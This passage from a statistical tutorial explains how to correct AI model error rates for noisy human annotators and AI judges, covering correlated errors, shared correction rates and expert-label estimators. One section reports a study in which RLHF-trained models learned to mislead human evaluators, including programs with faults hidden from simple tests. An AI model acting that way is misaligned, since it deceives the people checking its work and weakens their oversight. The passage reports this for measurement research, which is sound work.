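Suppose 800 of the 1,000 posts in the running case are easy and 200 are hard. The annotator catches 95% of errors on easy posts and 60% on hard ones, and wrongly flags 1% of right answers on easy posts and 10% on hard ones. Model A makes 10 errors on easy posts and 40 on hard ones, while model B makes 40 on easy posts and 10 on hard ones, so both have an error rate of 5%.

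The evaluator measures the annotator on a calibration set where easy posts make up 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The average rates are then q = 0.88 and r = 0.028.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on easy posts | 17.4 | 45.6 |
| Flags on hard posts | 40 | 25 |
| Flagged share | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| Corrected with the average rates | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Corrected within groups | 5.0% | 5.0% |

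The average rates work for model B because 80% of its errors are on easy posts, as in the calibration set. They fail for model A because the annotator catches only 67% of its errors. As a result, model A appears 1.5 points better than model B, although the two are equally good.

To correct within groups, the evaluator applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each group separately and adds up the errors. For model A, the annotator flags 20% of the answers on hard posts, so the corrected error rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 20%, or 40 errors. The same calculation for easy posts gives the other 10 errors.

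This fix makes the estimates less precise. Even if the evaluator knows all four rates exactly, the standard error for model A rises from 0.9 to 1.2 points, because q − r is only 0.5 on hard posts. The fix also works only for differences the evaluator can observe. If sarcastic posts are the hard ones and nobody has recorded which posts are sarcastic, the bias remains.

The groups should depend on something known before labelling, such as a post's length or topic. Grouping items by whether models disagree with the label does not work, because a wrong label also causes disagreement. Guo examined the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers were marked as getting wrong. On 71% of them, at least one classifier had named something that the careful relabelling also found in the picture. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised.

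### When the annotator and the model make the same mistakes

In blind labelling, hard items lead to shared mistakes, which Lam and Stork's independence assumption rules out. Let e be the annotator's error rate, 1 − a, and let s be the share of items on which annotator and model are both wrong. On yes/no questions they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

d = p + e − 2s.

The symmetric-noise correction assumes that s = pe. If the true s is larger than this by an amount c, the correction gives

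estimate = p − 2c / (2a − 1).

If an annotator is 80% accurate and makes mistakes independently of the model, both would be wrong on 10 of the 1,000 posts. If both are wrong on 25 instead, they disagree on 200 posts, and the corrected error rate is (0.20 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0. The corrected rate is zero whenever the annotator shares exactly half of the model's mistakes, whatever the annotator's accuracy.

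Difficulty alone can produce a smaller version of this bias. Suppose the annotator is 85% accurate on easy posts and 60% accurate on hard ones, which is 80% overall. Even if mistakes are independent within each group, the annotator and model A are both wrong on 17.5 posts on average, and the corrected error rate is 2.5% instead of the true 5%. Correcting each group separately gives the right answer, but with a standard error of 3.8 points, because the correction divides by 2a − 1, which is 0.2 on hard posts.

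Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, describes the same pattern for uncorrected figures. Independent mistakes in the reference labels usually make a classifier look worse than it is, and strongly correlated ones make it look better. In his most extreme simulation, the labels are 70% accurate and a classifier no better than a coin toss repeats every mistake in them, so it agrees with the labels on 80% of items.

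Shared mistakes can also distort calibration. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a test that detects 80% of cases is compared with a reference test that detects only 50%. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people, the first test appears to detect 96% of cases. An annotator's catch rate would be overstated in the same way if the expert who supplied the trusted answers missed the same subtle errors.

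Reviewing only the disagreements misses the errors that the model and the annotators share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined cases in which a model's answer differed from the annotators' label. The annotators were wrong and the model right in 10 of 35 cases for o3-mini and 13 of 31 for GPT-4o. The paper acknowledges that the annotators may also have been wrong where the models agreed with them, which would add to the models' errors. In the example with 25 shared mistakes, a perfect review of all 200 disagreements would find only half of the model's 50 errors.

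More opinions don't help if they share a bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a system that treats such opinions as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. For example, if reviewers are assumed to be independent and 80% accurate, each approval multiplies the odds that a label is right by four, so five approvals turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. But if all five reviewers approved an answer because it was long, the last four approvals add no evidence. Yang and colleagues also show that asking for a new label can sometimes settle which label is right when further reviews of the old one cannot.

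AI judges share many mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items that one automated judge had confidently got wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they were more accurate or came from the same developer. Replacing human annotators with a strong AI judge may therefore increase the number of mistakes shared with the model being judged.

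Correcting under a false independence assumption may still be better than not correcting. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study of medical tests, found that wrongly assuming independence caused bias and intervals that missed the true value too often, but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. Similarly, in the example with easy and hard posts, the corrected 2.5% is much closer to the true rate of 5% than the raw disagreement rate of 21.5% is.

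### Evidence that errors depend on the item

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, tested whether human mistakes depend only on an item's true class. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong. If the mistakes had been independent, 44% of images would have had at least one wrong label, but only 40% did, so the mistakes were somewhat clustered on the same images.

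Wei and colleagues tested whether errors cluster only because some classes are harder than others. They divided each class into five groups of similar-looking images and compared the human error patterns with those of simulated labels that had the same error rates for each class but no other structure. The human patterns varied much more between groups (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), so differences in difficulty between classes don't fully explain the clustering.

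Such a small p-value leaves little doubt that the dependence exists, but it doesn't measure its size. A training experiment gives a better idea of that. Classifiers trained with a standard method were 4 to 9 percentage points less accurate when they learned from the human labels than when they learned from the simulated ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was only about one point. Some apparent mistakes in that dataset were also defensible. For example, workers chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, which was officially labelled "flatfish".

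Chew and colleagues later split labelling error into three sources: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing influences such as distraction. They found evidence of each in a dataset where several people judged whether one sentence follows from another. An evaluator can deal with lasting tendencies by measuring each annotator separately. Item difficulty is harder to deal with because it may also affect the model.

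Accuracy can differ widely between items even when the average is high. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), AI judges using a basic prompt were 96.6% accurate overall. They were 98.1% accurate on items where the reference labels nearly agreed, but only 61.8% accurate on ambiguous ones. The ambiguous items accounted for 359 of their 406 errors. For a model that fails mainly on ambiguous items, the 96.6% average would be badly misleading.

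### Evidence that errors depend on the model

Error rates can also change when the items stay the same and only the model changes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from the same model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to give answers that people, or a program imitating people, rate highly.

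In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, together with the model's argument for it. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each task used 250 sampled questions, and the reading task used two versions of RLHF with different reward models.

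| Task and reward | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

These catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the drop. Lack of effort is also an unlikely cause, because the readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). The programming result is the least certain, because there were only ten evaluators and the rise in their overall error rate had a p-value of 0.049.

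RLHF barely changed how often the model was right. But if an evaluator had measured the annotators' error rates on the original model and reused them for the RLHF model, the model's corrected error rate would have appeared to fall by at least 26% in programming and by more than 40% in reading. This assumes that the annotators' false-alarm rate stayed the same.

The programming task suggests how this can happen. The evaluators usually tested programs with a few simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. Training therefore favoured programs with faults that simple inputs would not reveal. In one example, a program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, whereas the original model's program passed 58% and was easier to recognise as wrong. When the researchers rewarded true correctness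 instead, the model's wrong answers misled people much less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) questions the original study's training setup. The code had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer, and the reward model did not see the passages at all. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. After Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study.

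This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, and the size of the effect in normal training is uncertain. But the measurements still show that annotators caught far fewer of one model's errors than of another's on the same questions, so it is unsafe to assume that error rates are the same across models.

Differences in style may have a similar effect even without such training. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. If two models differ in these respects, the same annotator may have different catch rates for them.

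Automated evaluators have this problem too. The one used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark's developers considered the evaluator stable enough for relative grades, but warned that its errors may vary between the systems tested and so may not cancel when those systems are compared.

### One set of error rates for two models

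Measuring error rates once and using them for every model saves a lot of calibration work, and some recent methods do this. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) estimate one confusion matrix per annotator and use it for all items and all AI agents. They prove that the rankings become stable as the number of items grows, if this description of the annotators is correct. If it is not, a stable ranking could still overrate an agent that makes persuasive mistakes.

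Fiedler worked out how large the resulting bias can be. His annotators are AI judges, but the algebra is the same for people. Suppose the evaluator measures q and r on model B's answers and uses them to correct model A's flagged share. Model A's true error rate is p, and its flagged share is q_A p + r_A(1 − p). Subtracting r_B, dividing by J_B = q_B − r_B and then subtracting p gives

bias = [p(q_A − q_B) + (1 − p)(r_A − r_B)] / J_B.

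Model B's estimate has no such bias, so the estimated difference between the models has the full bias of model A's estimate. The correction divides by J_B, so a small mismatch in error rates causes a much larger bias when the judge is weak. If the judge flags both right and wrong answers five percentage points more often for model A than for model B, the bias is 0.05/J_B, which is about 6 points when J_B is 0.8 and 25 points when it is 0.2.

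Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. In one set of simulations, J was 0.05 higher for one model than for the other, and the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the truth too rarely even when J was moderate. In another set, J was 0.3 for the first model, and the gap between the two models' J values grew from zero. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its intervals contained the truth less often.

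The earlier biology case, in which a shared correction reversed the order of two models, shows this with real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. The next table restates the results as errors.

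| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Judge's catch rate | 43.5% | 55.3% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Flagged share | 33.3% | 21.8% |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates | 58.3% | 36.6% |

Gemma 3 is the better model, but it was already 11.5 points behind on the raw flags. The shared correction widened the gap to 21.8 points, with a 95% interval from 11.7 to 34.1, which excludes any lead for Gemma 3.

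Most of the error came from false alarms, because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's right answers and the correction allowed for only one in forty. With the rates in the table, the bias formula gives 28 points. A second judge, Mistral Large, also rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's right answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Since the judges came from different developers, the cause may be how Gemma 3 presented its reasoning.

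Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but did not give a useful answer. Gemma 3 was an estimated 6.6 points behind, but the judge's J for Gemma 3 was so low that the interval ran from 64 points behind to 35 points ahead.

### Checking whether the rates match

Fiedler proposes two checks before relying on a corrected comparison. J should be large enough for a stable estimate, and ΔJ, the difference between the two models' values of J, should be close to zero given its uncertainty. Both checks clearly failed in the biology case, where ΔJ was −0.35 with an interval from −0.51 to −0.19.

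Passing the checks does not guarantee a good comparison. On the mathematics questions, the same judge had a J of 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. Gemma 3 was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 5.7 points behind, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.6. The judge rejected 12.2% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 8.1% of Qwen's. According to the bias formula, this difference explains most of the error.

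ΔJ can miss such a mismatch because J combines two rates. If the judge is stricter with one model, by the same amount on right and wrong answers, q and r rise together and J stays the same, but the estimate still shifts. Evaluators should therefore also compare q and r separately, and Fiedler recommends reporting both rates with intervals.

Even a judge that makes large errors can produce a plausible raw comparison. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6, because the errors in the two models' accuracies happened to cancel. The verdicts gave accuracies of 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%.

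The checks also remove much of the benefit of sharing rates, because they require trusted answers for each model. A modest number may not be enough. Suppose an evaluator has 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each of two models, and the annotator has q = 0.8 and r = 0.04 for both models. The 95% interval for the difference in r would typically extend 5.4 percentage points either way. If r did differ by that much, the corrected figure for a model with a 5% error rate could shift by nearly 7 points.

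## When are expert labels on a random subset better than a correction?

So far, experts have only helped to measure an annotator's error rates, but an evaluator can also use their labels more directly. Suppose ordinary annotators or an AI judge have labelled all the answers cheaply. If experts label a random subset, the evaluator can measure how far off the cheap labels are on average and remove that difference, without needing to know how the mistakes came about.

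### Correcting by the average difference

Let a label be 1 if it marks the model's answer as wrong and 0 if it marks it as right. The estimate is then

p = flagged share of all answers + average of (expert label − cheap label) over the subset.

Suppose an annotator with q = 0.8 and r = 0.04 checks the model's answers on all 1,000 posts in the running case, and an expert labels a random 200 of them. On average, the expert finds 10 wrong answers in those 200, while the annotator flags 15.6 (8 real errors and 7.6 false alarms). The annotator's count is too high by 5.6, or 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 7.8% the annotator flags on average across all 1,000 posts gives the true error rate of 5%.

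This difference estimator is the basis of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *AutoEval Done Right* (2025) applies the same idea to model evaluation, using a small set of human labels to correct a larger set of AI labels.

The method needs no model of the noise because the average difference between the expert's and the annotator's judgements over all the answers is exactly the bias, whatever caused it. The earlier blind annotator was 80% accurate and shared 25 of the model's 50 mistakes. The two disagreed on 20% of the posts, and the symmetric-noise correction gave an error rate of zero. In a random 200 posts, an expert would find 10 model errors, while the annotator would disagree with the model 40 times. The difference is −15 percentage points, and adding it to 20% gives an error rate of 5%.

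### Do the cheap labels add precision?

An evaluator who has expert labels on a random subset could also ignore the cheap labels and report the experts' own figure. With m expert labels and n cheap ones on other answers, the variance of the difference estimator is

(variance of the cheap label)/n + (variance of the difference)/m.

The difference is nonzero only where the cheap label is wrong, so when n is large, the cheap labels help, roughly speaking, only if they are wrong less often than the model is. The annotator above mislabels 4.8% of the answers and the model gets 5% wrong, so the annotator's labels add almost nothing.

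A tuned version, known as PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the cheap labels a weight λ:

p = experts' flagged share in the subset + λ × (cheap flagged share elsewhere − cheap flagged share in the subset).

With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it is the experts' figure alone. When n is much larger than m, the best λ is the share of flagged answers that are wrong minus the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For this annotator, this is 0.51 − 0.01 = 0.50.

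The next table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for expert labels on 200 random answers and 100,000 cheap labels when the true error rate is 5%. The Rogan–Gladen column uses estimates of q and r from the same 200 answers.

| Source of the cheap labels | Experts alone | Difference | Tuned | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, q = 0.8, no false alarms | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
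| Checker, q = 0.8, r = 0.04 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Blind annotator, 80% accurate | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

In the last two rows, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than throwing the 100,000 cheap labels away.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that the order of the last three columns holds in general. In large samples, the difference estimator never has a higher variance than Rogan–Gladen, and their variances are equal only if the judge is perfect. Otherwise Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance because it divides by Youden's J. The best-tuned version of the difference estimator has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve with these data. The proof requires that the judge does better than chance and that the expert-labelled items are a random draw from the population being evaluated.

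Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with 2,000 items, of which experts labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. With a judge that was 60% accurate, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned ones. Such a judge is close to useless, though, because if half the true labels are "yes", its labels can reduce the variance of the experts' estimate by only 4%. The tuned estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the experts' labels.

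They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two AI responses. The AI judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with values of J between 0.14 and 0.46, and a random tenth of the votes served for calibration. The average widths of the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were

- 27 to 30 points for the tuned estimator,
- 35 to 44 points for the difference estimator,
- 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen.

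The comparison leaves out an estimate from the human votes alone. Each pair of models had only 41 to 49 human votes, but the usual formula would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points, narrower than any of the three. In theory, the tuned estimator cannot be worse than the human votes alone in large samples, but with so few votes, the uncertainty in λ may outweigh what the judge contributes.

### Which probabilities have to stay the same

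This ranking changes if the expert-labelled items come from somewhere else, such as an older calibration set. Lee and colleagues set out what each method then assumes, and the table restates those assumptions for a model's error rate.

| Method | What must be equal in the calibration set and the target population |
|---|---|
| Experts alone | P(wrong), the share of answers that are wrong |
| Average difference | The average of (true label − cheap label) |
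| Conditional calibration | P(wrong given flagged) and P(wrong given accepted) |
| Rogan–Gladen | P(flagged given wrong) and P(flagged given right), which are q and r |

Conditional calibration multiplies the share of answers in each group, flagged and accepted, by the share of that group found to be wrong. For yes/no labels and a large n, it gives the same result as the best-tuned estimator.

As mentioned earlier, Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased when the calibration set has a different error rate but the same q and r. The difference estimator is then off by

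(1 − J) × (error rate in the calibration set − error rate in the target population).

If half the answers in the calibration set are wrong, the annotator with q = 0.8 and r = 0.04 flags 42% of the set, 8 points fewer than the experts. Adding those 8 points to the 7.8% flagged in the running case gives 15.8%, about three times the true error rate. The tuned version gives 23%, and the experts' labels alone give 50%. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, the model's true accuracy was 50% and its accuracy in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Their judge had J = 0.6, so by the formula the difference estimator is biased by up to 10 points in either direction.

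Rogan–Gladen fails in the opposite situation, when q or r changes. In the earlier example of a new model that made only subtle errors, reusing the old rates gave an error rate of 1.4% instead of 2%. Expert labels on a random sample of that model's answers would show, on average, that the flagged share of 2.96% was 0.96 points too high, and subtracting the excess gives the correct 2%.

A random sample from the target population satisfies all the conditions in the table, apart from chance variation. But the evaluator has to collect a new sample for every model, whereas they can reuse measured values of q and r in many evaluations if those values are stable. With rates measured on 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for the annotator above would have a standard error of 0.8 points on 100,000 cheap labels, compared with at least 1.2 points using 200 new expert labels.

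### How often a judge saves human labels

Lee and colleagues also ask whether a fixed number of human labels is better spent on calibrating a judge or on estimating the error rate directly. For a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and labels an unlimited number of them, calibration followed by Rogan–Gladen is more precise if

a(1 − a) / (2a − 1)² < p(1 − p),

where a is the judge's accuracy. A judge that is 90% accurate passes this test only when the model's error rate is between 17% and 83%. One that is less than about 85% accurate never passes. When the model is wrong 5% of the time, the judge has to be about 96% accurate, and when the model is wrong 1% of the time, about 99%.

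Choi and colleagues tested this with real models. Eight language models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. For each pair they calculated a label-efficiency ratio, the number of human labels that direct sampling needs divided by the number that calibration needs for the same precision. The ratio was above 1, meaning that calibration needed fewer labels, for only six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark whose questions include images, it was never above 1.

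Calibration helped most when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The ratio was 1.45, so calibration would take 31% fewer human labels than direct sampling. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, the ratio was 0.25, so calibration would take four times as many labels as direct sampling, even though 84% of Claude's judgements were correct. Most judges reliably accepted right answers, but several also accepted many wrong ones.

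Even the six successful pairs save money only if human labels are expensive enough to justify running the judge. At October 2026 API prices, the break-even price of a human label was about $0.09 for the best pair and $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 for the others.

These ratios overstate the judges' usefulness in one respect, because they assume that the evaluator can pick the ideal numbers of right and wrong answers for calibration without extra work to find them. They also understate it, because they are calculated with the Rogan–Gladen form, and the tuned estimator can get some value from judges that fail this test. For the annotator with q = 0.8 and r = 0.04, the ratio is 0.65, yet the tuned estimator would need about 38% fewer expert labels than direct sampling. The result of six in 56 therefore applies only to the Rogan–Gladen form, and other ways of using a judge's labels may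 do better.

The same formula shows that a correction can be far better than expert sampling when the checker is known never to raise false alarms, because the evaluator then only has to measure q. With q = 0.8 and an error rate of 5%, the ratio is 76, so 100 sentinels are worth about 7,600 expert labels on random answers. This advantage depends on the false-alarm rate being exactly zero.

The same number of expert labels can also give a more accurate estimate if the evaluator chooses the sample well. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most of the answers were in one or two groups. The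 model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate, since it only determines the groups.

### When the experts make mistakes too

The difference estimator replaces the annotators' errors with the experts'. Suppose the expert in the running case is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers. On average, the expert then marks as wrong 47.5 of the 50 wrong answers and 47.5 of the 950 right ones, so the estimate averages 9.5% instead of the true 5%. At 99% accuracy, it would average 5.9%.

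Rogan–Gladen does not correct for the expert's mistakes if the same expert supplies its calibration labels. Half of the answers this expert calls wrong are right, so an annotator who catches 80% of wrong answers appears to catch only 42%, assuming the annotator and the expert make mistakes independently. The corrected error rate is again 9.5%.

In an appendix on imperfect human verifiers, Choi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the human labels themselves. Here that gives (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 5%. They also show how to recover the judge's true error rates from those measured against a fallible person, if the person's error rates are known and the judge and the person make mistakes independently among items with the same true label.

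In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) avoid modelling the annotators' errors by using the average difference twice. A classifier scores every item, annotators label a random sample of the items, and an expert decides the correct label for each item in a random part of that sample.

Suppose a model answers "yes" for 31% of 10,000 posts. Annotators label a random 1,000 of them and say "yes" to 38%, which is 7 points more than the model did on those posts. An expert then labels a random 250 of the 1,000 and says "yes" to 30%, which is 8 points less than the annotators did on the same 250. The estimated "yes" rate for all 10,000 posts is 31% + 7% − 8% = 30%, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the annotators' accuracy.

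The full method replaces the raw labels with predictions of the expert's label. Let g be a prediction from the classifier's score and the item's known features, and let h be a prediction that also uses the annotators' labels. A is the expert's label. As before, ξ is 1 if annotators label the item, which happens with probability π. In the same way, v is 1 if an annotated item goes to the expert, which happens with probability κ. The estimate of the mean label is the average over all items of

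g + (h − g) × ξ/π + (A − h) × ξv/(πκ).

The method relies on three assumptions:

- The evaluator selects items for the annotators at random, with known probabilities above zero.
- The evaluator selects annotated items for the expert in the same way. The probability may be higher where annotators disagree, but items on which they agree must also have a chance.
- The expert's label is the label the evaluator wants.

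Expert labels on a random subset still work when the annotators are biased or make the same mistakes as one another, because the annotators' labels are used only to help predict the expert's. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. It is important to know the probability that each item is sent to the expert, because choosing what to label next from earlier labels complicates the statistics, as *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* (2026) points out.

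Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 items. Two annotators labelled 10% of them, and an expert decided the true label for 10% or 25% of those. The aim was to estimate how strongly the true label depended on a feature of the item. The nested method reduced the typical error by 17% with good annotators and 10% with moderate ones, compared with using only the expert's labels. When the classifier and annotators were poor and the expert saw few items, the reduction was about 1%. It was about 15% on real Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had rated for personal attacks, although the true labels there were estimated from other crowd workers' ratings.

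If all items have the same selection probability, the reduction in variance is proportional to (1 − κ)/κ and to the average of (h − g)². The annotators' labels are therefore most useful when they contain information that the classifier's score lacks and the expert labels few items.

The same simulations gave less clear results for the mean label. With moderate annotators, the typical error was 1.9 points with expert labels alone, 1.7 with the nested method, and 1.6 when the annotators' majority vote was treated as the truth. About 43% of the true labels were "yes", so the annotators' two kinds of mistake largely cancelled. But the 95% intervals from the majority vote contained the true value only 57% of the time, compared with 95% for the nested method.

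The third assumption is the weakest. When Chew and Williams flipped an average of 5% of the expert's labels, more often for items with high values of the feature, the estimated effect was 13% too small and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time.

Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, collects several human labels per item instead of relying on a perfect expert. The method assumes that errors depend on neither the true label nor the content of the text. This assumption fails when some items are hard and people tend to make errors on the same ones. Nakamura therefore offers a way to test it using a few labels made by the researchers themselves.

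### Combining crowd and expert labels in one model

*Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) describes Maven, a Bayesian model that combines expert and crowd labels. Meta uses it to measure some of its production models. Maven uses the ranking of items by the evaluated model's scores, so the scores don't need to be accurate probabilities. It estimates the missing expert labels, and an evaluator can use these estimates to calculate many measures of performance. The results are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and vary less than those from expert labels alone.

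According to the paper's summary on the AISTATS conference site, Maven matched the variance of the expert-only estimate at a 42% lower labelling cost, with no detectable difference between the two estimates. That saving is larger than most of the judges tested by Choi and colleagues could offer, but the result comes from only one production model. Maven also relies on a statistical model of how crowd labels, expert labels and scores are related, and an error in that model could bias its results. The difference estimator avoids this risk but needs more expert labels.
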